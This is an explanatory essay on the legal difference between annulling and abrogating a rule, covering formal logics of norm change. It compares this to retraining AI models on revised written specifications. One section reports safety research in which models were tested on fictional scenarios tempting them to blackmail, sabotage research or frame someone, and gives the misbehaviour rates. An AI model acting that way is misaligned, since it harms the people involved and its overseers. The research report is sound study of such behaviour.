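# Annulment and Abrogation of Rules in Retrained AI Models

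## Two ways to remove a legal rule, and how models are trained on written rules

Legal systems have two broad ways to remove a rule. A legislature or court can end the rule from some date onward and leave its past effects in place, or it can remove the rule together with its past effects. Companies that build AI models face a similar problem when they train a model to follow a long written document about how it should behave, then revise the document and train again. What happens to the effects of a rule that the new version drops is much less clear than in law.

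*Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008), a paper on how to represent such removals in formal logic, illustrates the legal difference with a small welfare system. In 2006, one rule classes anyone with a yearly income under 5,000 euros as needy, and another lets needy people live in a council house for free. A woman who earns 4,000 euros counts as needy, so she gets a house. In 2007, the legislature removes the income rule.

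If the legislature removes the rule and everything that followed from it, the removal counts from 2006. Legally, she was then never needy, so she loses her right to the house, which depended on her being needy. If the legislature only ends the rule, lawyers can argue that she keeps the house because she got it under a rule that was valid at the time.

The second case becomes more complicated if the legislature also passes two new rules in 2007, one defining needy as having an income under 3,000 euros and another making needy people eligible for medical aid. The woman still earns 4,000. If her old status carried over into 2007, she would qualify for medical aid even though she earns more than the new limit. So, as Governatori and Rotolo reconstruct the argument, she keeps her right to the house but loses the status that produced it, and an indirect effect of the rule lasts longer than the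 direct one. They also allow for cases where every past effect should carry over, and cases where the legislature ends a rule for the future and also cancels a few of its past effects.

A *norm* is a rule that attaches a consequence to stated conditions (for example, anyone with an income under 5,000 euros counts as needy). *Abrogation* removes a norm from a given time onward and leaves some or all of its earlier effects in place. Lawyers usually describe it as applying *ex nunc*, "from now on". *Annulment* removes a norm together with the effects it has already produced, so it applies *ex tunc*, "from the start". An abrogation can also block some past effects, but if it blocked all of them it would be an annulment.

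*Derogation*, by contrast, leaves a norm in force and adds an exception to it. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a 30% Italian income tax with a special rate of 25% for residents of Emilia-Romagna. The paper formalizes the exception by adding two rules, one that yields the 25% rate and one that only stops the 30% rate from applying. It also treats annulling a norm and derogating from it at the same time as a conflict. This makes sense because a norm has to exist for there to be an exception to it.

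All of this depends on dates, and a single norm has several. Suppose parliament passes the income rule on 15 November 2005, sets 1 January 2006 as its starting date, and bases it on income earned during 2005. The norm is *valid*, meaning it is part of the legal system, from 15 November. It is *in force* from 1 January, when an official can first use it to decide that somebody is needy. It *applies* to 2005, most of which had passed before the norm existed. Postponing the start to 2007 would change only when the norm is in force.

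Real statutes have these gaps too. The *Interpretation Act 1978*, a British statute about how to read other statutes, was passed on 20 July 1978 but was not wholly in force until 1 January 1979. Its default rule is that an Act that names no starting date comes into force at the beginning of the day it receives Royal Assent, so validity and force begin together. Parliament may also repeal an Act in the same session it passed it, so an Act can be repealed before anyone has been able to use it.

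### Repeal that leaves the past alone

English-speaking legislatures mostly call abrogation "repeal", and they have general statutes, which lawyers call savings provisions, about what a repeal leaves in effect. The American federal one is *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), section 109 of title 1 of the United States Code, in wording that dates from 1947. Under it, repealing a statute does not extinguish any penalty, forfeiture or liability incurred under that statute, unless the repealing Act expressly provides otherwise.

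Courts treat the repealed statute as "still remaining in force" for the purpose of enforcing liabilities incurred before the repeal. If someone breaks a criminal statute in March and Congress repeals it in June, a prosecutor can still bring the case in September, but the statute doesn't apply to conduct after the repeal. The same is true of a temporary statute that expires.

Section 16 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* is the British counterpart, and it is broader. Unless a contrary intention appears, a repeal does not affect the previous operation of the old law or "anything duly done or suffered" under it. Section 16 also preserves penalties and obligations, any investigation or court case about them, and any right or privilege that a person has acquired. The woman in the council house could point to that protection for acquired rights, but she would have much less to point to in section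 109, which refers to penalties, forfeitures and liabilities.

Both provisions are defaults. Express words override the American one, while the British one has the looser test of a contrary intention. So knowing that the legislature abrogated a norm does not fully settle which effects survive. That also depends on the savings provision and on what the legislature wrote into the particular repeal.

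Repeal and annulment can also differ in whether they bring back an earlier law. Under Britain's Interpretation Act, if Parliament repeals statute A by passing statute B and some years later repeals B, A stays repealed unless Parliament adds words reviving it. Annulling B should, at least in principle, leave A in force, because B would be treated as never having repealed it. So even someone who cares only about the law from today onward may need to know whether B was repealed or annulled.

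Legislatures often replace a rule instead of deleting it. The same Act sets two defaults for this case. The old enactment stays in force until its substitute comes into force, so there is no gap between them. Regulations that ministers made under the old enactment also stay in force if the new one would have allowed them, and the Act treats the new enactment as their legal basis.

More recently, local coronavirus restrictions from 2020 for Leicester, Bolton, Bradford and other places temporarily applied section 16, according to the annotations to the Act. The likely reason is that these restrictions changed quickly, and a prosecution for breaking one could easily reach court after the restriction had ended.

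### Annulment, and where it stops

European Union law has a clear case of annulment. Under Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, when somebody successfully challenges an act of an EU institution, the Court of Justice declares the act void. This ordinarily means that the act was void from the start, but if the Court thinks it necessary, it can name effects of the act, including past ones, that will stand as definitive.

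Italy annuls laws less directly. Under Article 136 of the Constitution, a law that the Constitutional Court finds unconstitutional ceases to have effect on the day after the decision is published, which on its own sounds like abrogation. Article 30 of Law 87 of 1953 adds that from that day nobody may apply the norm. This ban extends to events before the decision, because a judge who hears a dispute about last year must now decide it without the norm.

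Governatori and Rotolo use this sort of procedure to question the idea that abrogation never applies to past events. An ordinary court suspends a trial because the norm it would have to apply seems to infringe fundamental rights, and it asks the constitutional court to decide. That decision comes after the events in the case, so if it affected only later events, the person whose trial raised the question would not benefit from it.

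However, Italian law normally keeps a dispute closed once it has ended in a final judgment, even when the court relied on a norm that has since been struck down. The main exception is for criminal convictions. Under Article 30, if a final conviction rested on the unconstitutional norm, any sentence still being served ends, as do the conviction's other criminal effects.

In judgment 10 of 2015 the Constitutional Court went further and struck down a tax only for the future. The tax was a surcharge on the corporate tax of energy companies, known as the Robin Hood tax. Refunding years of payments would have left a gap in public finances, and the Constitution requires a balanced budget. Companies that had paid got no refund under the ruling, including the company whose claim had brought the question to the Court. By the definitions above, this looks much more like an abrogation carried out by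 judges than an annulment, even though the Court struck down the tax because it was unconstitutional.

### How a written rule gets into a model

A *specification* is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's, for its model Claude, is called the constitution. Like statutes, specifications have versions, and developers expect to change them. But while a judge can read the statute when deciding a case, a trained model usually answers without the specification in its input, so the specification has to shape the model's behavior earlier, during training.

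Training begins with *pretraining*, which uses most of the computation. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* explains that the model goes through an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. An explainer from the University of New Mexico illustrates this by giving two versions of the same small model a message from a person who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The version with only pretraining treats the message as text to continue, while the version with further training treats it as a question from somebody who wants help.

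Some developers then add *midtraining*, which is further training on ordinary-looking documents to instil particular facts or motivations, usually before the chat training. The Alignment Forum post *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a version of this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers started from a short list of desired traits and generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini already has them.

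*Fine-tuning* uses a smaller, targeted set of examples, typically prompts paired with the kind of response the developer wants. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers can introduce a rule at any of these later stages, as a document about the rule, an example of someone following it, or part of what the scorer rewards.

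*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its models toward the Spec and evaluates them against it, and that the Spec "is descriptive, but it is also a target". OpenAI usually aims for it to describe behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead. Some of the Spec is hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, but a larger part is defaults that they can. The company describes the document as an interface and leaves out most details of how OpenAI produces the behaviour.

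So a new sentence in the Spec does not take effect at a set time, as a statute can. OpenAI gives several reasons why its deployed models do not fully match the text. Training may lag behind an update or accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, and no training run covers every situation users will bring up. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios to track the gap between the Spec and its models' behavior.

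In one of OpenAI's examples, the Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard problem that requires calculation. Models now learn this habit through reinforcement learning, so they would presumably keep it even if OpenAI deleted the advice.

Anthropic uses its document more directly in training. *Claude's new constitution* describes how the company uses the text at various stages of training and has Claude write training data from it. This data, which can be used to train later versions of Claude, includes material that teaches the constitution's content, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. Amanda Askell, one of the document's two lead authors, told Lawfare that the aim is to train nothing into the model that goes against the constitution. The text also has final authority over Anthropic's other guidance,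 roughly as a country's constitution does over its other laws.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) reads less like a legal code than its name suggests. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate good judgment, and they keep strict rules for a few high-stakes matters. They write mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers. They expect parts of their current thinking to look misguided later, and they intend to revise the document. The emphasis on judgment makes the legal comparison harder. A hard constraint has the structure of a norm, with a condition and a consequence, so one can at least say what withdrawing it would mean, but this is less obvious for a paragraph about good judgment.

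*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a written text is used to shape a model's behaviour. One of its datasets contains conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. The researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude draft and then improve a scenario for a section. Claude then wrote a response, with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section.

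They tested the trained models on fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The final rewrite mattered most. Models misbehaved in 19% of cases without it and about 1% with it. So the wording of the constitution can greatly affect behaviour even though it works through examples.

In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses under extra instructions that drew out the assistant's ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. The model had learned from responses written under instructions it did not see. Withdrawing such an instruction afterwards would not change the responses already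 in the dataset or a model trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. They suspect that in situations safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that a model's old habits can return without anyone restoring them, unlike repealed British law, which stays repealed unless Parliament revives it.

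Training produces a set of *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Each batch of examples slightly changes many of them. Training doesn't label the weights with the sentences of the specification behind those examples, and one weight can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. A legislature can repeal the 5,000-euro rule by finding it and striking it out, but an engineer can't do the same in a model because the weights contain no list of rules.

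Training on a rule can also have effects well beyond the rule. Askell and colleagues give the example of teaching Claude always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. They worry that Claude would learn, more broadly, that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. That would be an indirect effect, a bit like the council house. But a lawyer could look up the separate rule that gave the right to the council house. If Anthropic trained on the advice rule and later deleted it, the document would contain no sentence about the self-protective trait to delete.

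## Why deleting a rule from a set does not capture the difference

The simplest way to model the removal of a rule is to treat the legal system as a set and remove the rule from it, which requires no dates. In 2008, Governatori and Rotolo tried to distinguish annulment from abrogation this way and concluded that it works only in part. Their attempts failed for different reasons, and the last failure led them to use a temporal logic.

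They started from AGM, a general theory of how a rational person should change their beliefs, which itself came out of work on law. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021) recount in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* that Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were the first to use logic to study changes to a legal code. Peter Gärdenfors then joined them, and the three developed the theory, which is named after their initials.

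### How AGM removes a belief

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set* K, which contains everything that follows logically from its sentences. *Expansion*, K + a, adds a sentence a and whatever then follows, even if the result is contradictory. *Contraction*, K − a, changes K so that it no longer implies a. *Revision* adds a but keeps the set consistent, usually by first contracting K by the negation of a. For a legal code, the three logicians treated contraction as removing a norm and revision as amending the code.

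Contraction takes more than deleting one sentence. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who believes that Sweden is in Europe, that all European swans are white, and that the bird in their trap is a swan from Sweden. To stop believing that the bird is white, they also have to give up or weaken one of the beliefs that imply it. They might weaken the belief about swans to "all European swans are white or black".

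AGM doesn't determine which belief to remove, but it limits the choice with postulates. The result of contracting K by a must still be a belief set (*closure*) and contain nothing new (*inclusion*). It must not contain a, unless a is a logical truth (*success*). If K does not contain a, nothing changes (*vacuity*), and contracting K by logically equivalent sentences gives the same result (*extensionality*).

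The most disputed postulate is *recovery*, which is meant to ensure that contraction removes as little as possible. It requires that if K contained a, then K ⊆ (K − a) + a, so adding a back restores everything that the contraction removed. To satisfy recovery, K − a has to keep a sentence "if a then c" for every c that was in K. A legal code contracted this way would be full of leftover conditionals that no legislature wrote.

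Legislatures write a limited list of rules, and officials work out what follows from them. Logicians call such a list a *base*, and *base revision* changes the list and then recalculates the conclusions.

The difference matters because two bases can yield the same conclusions today but different ones after the same change. If A is a fact, a code with the rules A⇒B and B⇒C yields A, B and C, and so does a code with those two rules plus A⇒C. If the legislature deletes A⇒B, the two-rule code loses B and C, while the three-rule code loses only B. Maranhão and colleagues note more generally that how the rules are formulated can be irrelevant at any one moment and still matter once the law changes.

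A base can also allow several ways of removing one conclusion. In another of their examples, one rule makes Brasília the capital of Brazil and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. A later law puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. Lawyers then have to drop the conclusion that it must be in Brasília. They could do so by giving up the rule about the capital, the rule about the administration, or both. *Kernel contraction*, the basic method for bases, finds each smallest group of sentences that implies the unwanted conclusion and removes at least one sentence from every group, but it doesn't specify which. An explicit repeal avoids this problem by naming the rule.

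### Rules that can lose

In the classical logic that AGM assumes, a general rule and its exception contradict each other. Governatori and Rotolo therefore use *defeasible logic*, which allows conclusions to be withdrawn when new information is added. A theory in this logic consists of the indisputable facts of a case, a set of rules, and a priority relation that ranks some rules above others. A *strict rule*, A→B, always gives its conclusion when its premises are indisputable, and a *defeasible rule*, A⇒B, normally does. A *defeater*, A⇝B, can block the opposite of B but cannot establish B. In the Italian tax example, the rule that only stopped the 30% rate from applying was a defeater.

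To derive B defeasibly, there must be a strict or defeasible rule for B whose premises hold, and no strict proof of not-B. Every rule for not-B, including defeaters, must also either have a premise that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule for B whose premises hold. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows.

Suppose a town has a rule that residents pay to use the swimming pool and a stronger rule that pensioners do not. A resident pensioner swims for free. If the town deletes the pensioner rule, it now follows that she has to pay. Deleting a rule can therefore add a conclusion, which AGM's inclusion postulate forbids. Governatori and Rotolo accept this departure from AGM because it comes with any logic of this cautious kind.

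### Editing the conclusions

Their first attempt replaces the theory with a flat list of every conclusion derivable from it, writes each conclusion as a separate rule, and deletes the one to be contracted. This satisfies all the AGM postulates but gives the wrong result in a very small example.

The fact A and the rules A⇒B and B⇒C give the conclusions {A, B, C}. Annulling A⇒B should remove both B and C, since C depended on B. But contracting this set by B leaves {A, C}, because nothing in the set connects C to B.

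One repair is to remove B along with everything that follows from it, but this can remove too much. The method treats B as the only fact, applies the rules, and subtracts the result, which here correctly gives {A, B, C} − {B, C} = {A}. But if the code also contains A⇒C, then C follows directly from A and should survive. The method still removes C, because B alone yields {B, C}, and so it cancels the effect of A⇒C, which nobody annulled.

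Governatori and Rotolo give a worse example, in which a tax code contains the rule HighIncome ⇒ TopMarginalRate and the facts include that a man called Nino has a high income. Contracting HighIncome to correct the evidence in Nino's case leaves TopMarginalRate in the code as a rule with no premises, so people pay the top rate no matter what they earn. Governatori and Rotolo conclude that norm change should leave facts alone, since the facts of a case are there for applying norms. The postulates don't rule out this mistake because they cover only the conclusions before and after the contraction, not which rule produced each one.

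### Blocking the rule

The next attempt keeps the facts and rules and adds exceptions. To annul A⇒B, one adds a defeater against B. The crudest version blocks B even if an independent rule also supports it. The improved version ranks the defeater below every other rule for B, so it stops only the annulled one. This gives the right result in both small examples. With A⇒B and B⇒C, the defeater blocks B, so C no longer follows. If A⇒C is added, C still follows from A.

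The annulled rule, however, is still in the code. Governatori and Rotolo object that annulment removes a norm, and they think this method suits derogation better. The leftover rule can also change the outcome of a case. Suppose the town annuls the pensioner rule with a defeater. Nobody can now derive that the pensioner swims for free. But the pensioner rule still applies to her and still outranks the residents' rule, so nobody can derive that she has to pay either. If the town had deleted the pensioner rule, she would have to pay under the residents' rule.

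For abrogation, they use a more elaborate version of the same method, which fits cases like the council house, where a status ends but a right based on it continues. It works as follows:

1. Add a defeater that stops the abrogated rule from yielding B.
2. Invent a stand-in, B′, and add it as a conclusion with no premises.
3. Copy every rule that has B as a premise, put B′ in its place, and give the copy the same priorities as the original.

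In their example, A and D are facts, and the rules are A⇒B, B⇒C and D⇒¬C, with B⇒C ranked above D⇒¬C. After A⇒B is abrogated, B no longer follows, but B′ does. The copied rule B′⇒C then yields C and still takes priority over D⇒¬C. If the code also contained E⇒B and E were a fact, B would follow from that rule as before.

This handles one pattern of abrogation, in which the direct effect ends and the indirect effects stay. It can't keep both B and C, as some abrogations do, and it leaves the abrogated rule in the code.

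The stand-in also causes a problem because B′ has no premises in the printed definition. It therefore holds in every case, and C follows even for someone who never satisfied A. This doesn't show up in the worked example because A is a fact there. Writing A⇒B′ instead would fix this, but then a person who first satisfies A ten years after the abrogation would also get C. An abrogation should preserve rights people acquired before it and prevent people from acquiring them afterward. A theory without dates can't distinguish these cases unless someone adds the date as a fact.

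### Deleting the rule

One could also delete the rule from the set and change nothing else, which works well for annulment. B and C disappear if they depended on the rule, anything with independent support stays, the facts don't change, and the pensioner has to pay.

Deleting a rule from a set does not capture abrogation. A timeless theory derives every conclusion from the rules it contains now, so deleting a rule always removes whatever depended on it, including effects that abrogation should leave in place. Plain deletion therefore amounts to annulment. Abrogation is harder to express, even though it sounds like the milder operation.

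Governatori and Rotolo's last repair is to delete the rule and then restore chosen conclusions from among those that followed from B and no longer do. Expansion adds each chosen conclusion back as a rule without premises that ranks above any existing rule against it. Of their attempts, this is the closest to how lawyers describe abrogation, because the rule is gone and one can keep B, C, both or neither. In law, a savings provision or the repealing Act settles which conclusions to keep, but the logic leaves that choice open.

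Even this version has a gap as printed, because expansion leaves the theory unchanged whenever the opposite conclusion is already derivable. Suppose the town abrogates the pensioner rule but wants to honour free passes it has already issued. Once the rule is gone, the residents' rule implies that the pensioner has to pay, so trying to restore her free entry by expansion has no effect. Using revision instead would presumably fix this, since revision first removes the conflicting conclusion.

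### One past with two contents

Governatori and Rotolo's own objection to the last repair concerns retroactive change. Suppose the legislature adds a rule r to a legal system T0, giving T1, and then removes a rule s, giving T2. If the removal of s counts from the start, it seems that one could go back to T0, remove s there, and then add r again. Governatori and Rotolo consider this procedure and reject it.

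In the counterexample, T0 initially contains only the fact A. The legislature adds A⇒B and B⇒C with effect from T0, and later removes A⇒B, also with effect from T0. After the addition, C counts as having held at T0, but after the removal it no longer does. Representing both answers requires two versions of T0, and a simple sequence of theories stores only one.

Overwriting T0 at each step would give the right answer for today but lose the earlier one. That matters if a court decided a case between the two changes and correctly held that C had applied all along. Someone who later asks whether that decision should stand needs to know both what the law for T0 was when the court decided and what it is now. Deleting rules and blocking them with defeaters both have this problem. Governatori and Rotolo conclude that every version of a legal system needs its own account of the past, and propose a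 logic with two timelines to provide it.

### Defences of the timeless approach

Rotolo (2010) later softened the verdict, arguing in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* that base revision can capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation "under some restrictions". In the same year, Governatori and Rotolo repeated the negative verdict in a journal article and presented the two timelines as the solution. The two positions are compatible if base revision is good enough for a restricted class of changes and the timelines are used for the rest.

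Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues (2013) stopped looking for a single operation and, in *Legal contractions*, used "legal contraction" as an umbrella term for removing rules, adding exceptions and changing priorities. They also found that deleting a legal conclusion sometimes requires changing the intermediate conclusions that lead to it. This seems right, since deletion and defeaters produce such different results for the pensioner.

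Another approach keeps AGM but applies it to rules. *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) replaces AGM's sentences with pairs of sentences, a condition and a consequence, so that one can contract a rule directly. The postulates then become harder to satisfy. Maranhão and colleagues report that closure, inclusion, vacuity, success and recovery can all hold together in a rule logic that allows reasoning by cases, but not in the simplest rule logic or in one that lets the conclusion of one rule serve as the premise of another. The last result is awkward for the law, because the right to a council house comes from such a chain of rules.

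Maranhão and colleagues also give the fullest defence of AGM against Governatori and Rotolo. They distinguish whether a rule belongs to the legal system from whether it has effects. A defeater changes only the effects, while an AGM contraction takes content out of the system, which is what people ordinarily mean by removing a rule. They recall Alchourrón's complaint that defeasible logic hides the real change, a change of premises. They also grant that both methods can produce the same obligations.

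This is a good argument against modelling repeal with defeaters, but it doesn't help much to separate annulment from abrogation, because in Governatori and Rotolo's sense both remove the rule from the system and they differ in what happens to its effects. Maranhão and colleagues themselves think the defeasible approach handles those effects more naturally.

Tamargo and colleagues, including Governatori and Rotolo, think that standard AGM suits changes in obligations and permissions better than changes in norms. Their version of belief revision attaches intervals of time to sentences. In their example, people who were unemployed from 1980 to 1983 get a tax exemption from 1984 to 1986. A new government revokes it for 1985 and 1986, so the revised rule covers only 1984. The exemption for 1985 returns after an agreement with labour unions, and then the legislature abolishes the exemption for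 both 1985 and 1986. The intervals can represent the final result, an exemption for 1984 alone, but they record only the years that the exemption covers, so the revised rule doesn't show that the law had also exempted people for 1985.

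## A logic with two timelines

Governatori and Rotolo set out their logic with two timelines in the second part of their 2008 work. They treat the legal system as a sequence of versions, called *repositories*, with a new one whenever the law changes. Each repository also has an internal timeline, which covers the past and future according to that version of the law. A retroactive Act of 2007 therefore leaves the 2006 repository unchanged but gives the 2007 repository different content for 2006.

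Tamargo and colleagues use taxi rules to show that the same question can have different answers in different repositories. A city requires taxis licensed from 2015 onward to be yellow. A couple of years later, it adds that taxis licensed from 2018 onward must be black. The yellow rule now covers only licences from 2015 to 2017, but that became true only when the city added the black rule. A taxi licensed in 2018 must be yellow according to the 2016 repository, but black according to today's.

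### Reading the notation

The logic is defeasible logic with times attached to statements, rules and conclusions. A typical rule looks like this, with the times after each caret printed as superscripts in the original:

`(r1 : a^10 ⇒ b^(10, pers))^(10, pers) @ (1, pers)`

The rule is easiest to read from the right. It belongs to repository 1 and to later repositories until something changes it. Inside a repository, it is in force from time 10 onward. If a holds at time 10, then b normally holds from time 10 onward. The label "pers" means *persistent*. The alternative, "tran" (*transient*), limits a conclusion or a rule to one moment, or a rule to one repository.

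The 1 is a version number, and the 10 is a moment on that version's internal timeline. Governatori and Rotolo use separate scales to keep their examples simple, but in a real legal system both would be calendar dates.

A conclusion from this rule is written +∂ 10@1 b^10, which means that with the rules in force at time 10 in repository 1, one can defeasibly derive that b holds at time 10. A minus sign in place of the plus means that no such derivation exists.

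The two times can differ. In a hypothetical tax law, a rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50%, computed on 28 February, for anyone whose taxable income has passed $100,000 by 31 January. On 15 February the legislature lowers the rate to 30%. An employee who passed the threshold on 4 January has a top rate of 50% if she files on 20 January and 30% if she files after 15 February. Both results give her rate as of 28 February, but she derives them on different dates, with different rules in force.

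The first step in answering a question in this logic is to collect everything in the chosen repository, including whatever persists from earlier repositories. The second is to keep only the rules in force at the chosen derivation time. The rest is an ordinary defeasible proof, except that each premise must hold at the time specified in its rule.

Priorities between rules can also vary with time. In January 2007, South East Queensland banned garden watering by default but allowed it at odd-numbered properties on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. For those properties, the permission outranked the ban on Tuesdays, and the order was reversed on Mondays.

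### Rules about rules

Legislatures change laws by passing new ones, and the logic represents this with *meta-rules*, whose conclusions are themselves rules. It treats a rule's name, such as r1, as a function that takes a repository and a time and returns the rule's content, meaning its premises and conclusion. An amendment changes the content but keeps the name.

Meta-rules can have conditions. The Eighteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution banned the manufacture of liquor, and the Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in 1933. Tamargo and colleagues point out that the Twenty-first Amendment would take effect only if the states ratified it within seven years. In this logic, the Twenty-first Amendment would be a meta-rule whose premise is ratification and whose conclusion is that the Eighteenth Amendment is cancelled.

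In basic defeasible logic the rules are given, but here one has to derive a rule before using it. This involves defeating every argument that the rule has different content at that time in that repository. If two amendments give a section different wording for the same date and neither has priority, nobody can derive either wording.

### What carries over

Rules normally persist from one repository to the next, as statutes do. Governatori and Rotolo define a family of logics that differ in whether conclusions also persist. Each rule or fact has its own label, persistent or transient, but the persistence of conclusions between repositories is a setting for the whole logic. With *conclusion persistence* switched on, a conclusion derivable in repository 1 also holds in repository 2, unless something there defeats it.

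Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues had already used variants of temporal defeasible logic to distinguish legal changes that leave conclusions in place from changes that block them (*Variants of temporal defeasible logics for modelling norm modifications*, 2007).

Derivations can also persist inside a repository. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, rule r exists only in repository 1, is in force at time 10, and yields b from time 20 onward. Rule s is in force at time 15 and yields c from time 30 onward if b holds at time 30. Since b persists, one can derive at time 10 that b will hold at time 30, but s isn't in force yet. If derivations persist within the repository, that conclusion is still available at time 15, and s yields c. If conclusions also persist between repositories, c holds in repository 2 as well, although r is gone.

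### Void rules and empty rules

Governatori and Rotolo's numbered definitions distinguish abrogation from annulment by the content each gives the removed rule. Abrogating a rule r adds a meta-rule without premises that turns r into the *void rule*, ⊥, from a chosen time onward. Annulling r turns it into the *empty rule*, ∅. Both changes occur in a later repository than the one that introduced r and persist in the repositories that follow. If the system doesn't contain r, neither operation changes anything.

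Tamargo and colleagues explain the two symbols most clearly. A void rule still exists, but it has no premises and no conclusion, so it produces nothing. An empty rule means there is no rule, because the function has no value at that point.

Neither void nor empty rules yield new conclusions. They differ in whether an old conclusion can carry over, because the proof condition requires that the rule behind it not be empty in the current repository. A void rule meets this requirement, so if r once yielded b, then b can survive the abrogation of r but not its annulment. If conclusions never persisted between repositories, void and empty rules would give the same results.

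The distinction is easy to miss in the paper because the discussion before the definitions uses ∅ for both operations, and a later passage describes an annulled rule as ⊥. The definitions are consistent, and Tamargo and colleagues follow them.

This fixes the timeless version of abrogation's problem with dates. If the legislature abrogates the 5,000-euro rule in 2007, the conclusion about the woman in the council house can carry over from the 2006 repository. A man whose income first falls below the limit in 2007 has no earlier conclusion to carry over, and no new one can be drawn from the void rule.

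It does not by itself produce the mixed result in which she keeps the council house but loses her status as needy, because with conclusion persistence switched on, her right to the house and her status would both carry over. One would presumably have to add a defeater against her status from 2007 onward, and none against her right to the house.

The date of a removal also affects the outcome, independently of the void and empty rules. If a norm is void only from 2012, the 2013 repository retains its old content for 2011, so a court can still apply it to events of that year. *Changes to Temporary Norms* (Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo, 2017) mentions abrogations that reach back to a norm's first application. Such a norm, known as a ghost norm, has no period of validity left, but its effects can continue.

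Tamargo and colleagues also work through a hypothetical case based on real Italian provisions. Act 124 of July 2008 suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other senior officials during their time in office. Under the penal code, a crime lapses after a certain period. This period starts when somebody commits the crime and pauses while any law suspends the proceedings. In the hypothetical case, a prosecutor accuses the prime minister in 2007 of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006.

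If parliament abrogates the Act on 1 January 2011, the suspension still counts for the years before that, so the limitation period has run only from the start of 2006 to July 2008, or two and a half years. If the Constitutional Court annuls the Act on the same day, it is as if the suspension had never happened, so five years have passed. Annulling the law that protected the prime minister would bring him closer than abrogating it to the point at which the crime lapses.

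In the formal version, abrogation makes the Act void from 2011, and annulment makes it empty from 2008. Both changes enter the 2011 repository, so the 2009 repository still contains the conclusion that the proceedings were suspended in 2009. For the annulment, Tamargo and colleagues add a defeater against the suspension, in case that conclusion carries over from an earlier repository. They warn that the general procedure for blocking old conclusions "can be very complex".

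### Annulling a rule and what depended on it

The procedure is complex because an empty rule stops only its own conclusions from carrying over. Governatori and Rotolo show this with six statements and four rules. In repository 1, a, c and f are facts at time 10, and the rules are:

- r1: a ⇒ b
- r2: b and c ⇒ d
- r3: d ⇒ e
- r4: f ⇒ e

Suppose a woman has a low income (a), is on the waiting list for housing (c) and works in the town (f). Her low income makes her needy (b). Because she is needy and on the list, she gets a council house (d). Council tenants get a parking permit (e), and so do people who work in the town. All six statements hold at time 10 in repository 1. The legislature then removes r1 with effect from time 10, which produces repository 2.

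If this is an abrogation, r1 becomes void but b carries over. Rules r2 and r3 are still in force, so d and e still hold.

If the change is an annulment, r1 becomes empty and b does not carry over. But d would still carry over, because nobody has revoked r2 and both of its premises held in repository 1. She would keep a house that depended entirely on an annulled status. Governatori and Rotolo therefore have to trace the consequences of b and remove them, except for conclusions that have other support.

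They begin with the *dependence set*, which contains every statement that might depend on b. The set starts with b. Any rule with a premise in the set then adds its conclusion, and this repeats until there is nothing new to add. Here r2 adds d and r3 adds e, so the set is {b, d, e}. The permit is in the set even though r4 supports it separately, because the set shows only possible dependence.

Each statement in the set gets a marker, written ann(b), ann(d) or ann(e), which means that the annulment has cancelled that statement. The construction has five steps:

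1. Make r1 empty from time 10 in repository 2.
2. Add ann(b) as a conclusion without premises, together with a defeater against b.
3. Copy every rule that has a premise in the dependence set, and replace those premises and the conclusion with their markers. The copy of r2 is "c and ann(b) ⇒ ann(d)", and the copy of r3 is "ann(d) ⇒ ann(e)".
4. For each copied rule, add a defeater that blocks the original conclusion if its marker holds. These are ann(d) ⇝ ¬d and ann(e) ⇝ ¬e.
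5. Find any rule that supports d or e from premises outside the set, and add a rule with the same premises against the marker. For r4, this is f ⇒ ¬ann(e).

She loses the house because c and ann(b) together yield ann(d), which triggers the defeater against d. For the permit, the copy of r3 supports ann(e), but the rule based on f opposes it and has priority. So ann(e) doesn't follow, the defeater against e never applies, and r4 still yields e. She would keep the permit even without the priority, because two conflicting rules of equal rank would leave ann(e) unproven.

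At time 10, the results are as follows:

| Statement | Repository 1 | Repository 2, r1 abrogated | Repository 2, r1 annulled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (low income) | holds, as a fact | holds | holds |
| b (needy) | holds, by r1 | holds, carried over | does not hold |
| c (on the waiting list) | holds, as a fact | holds | holds |
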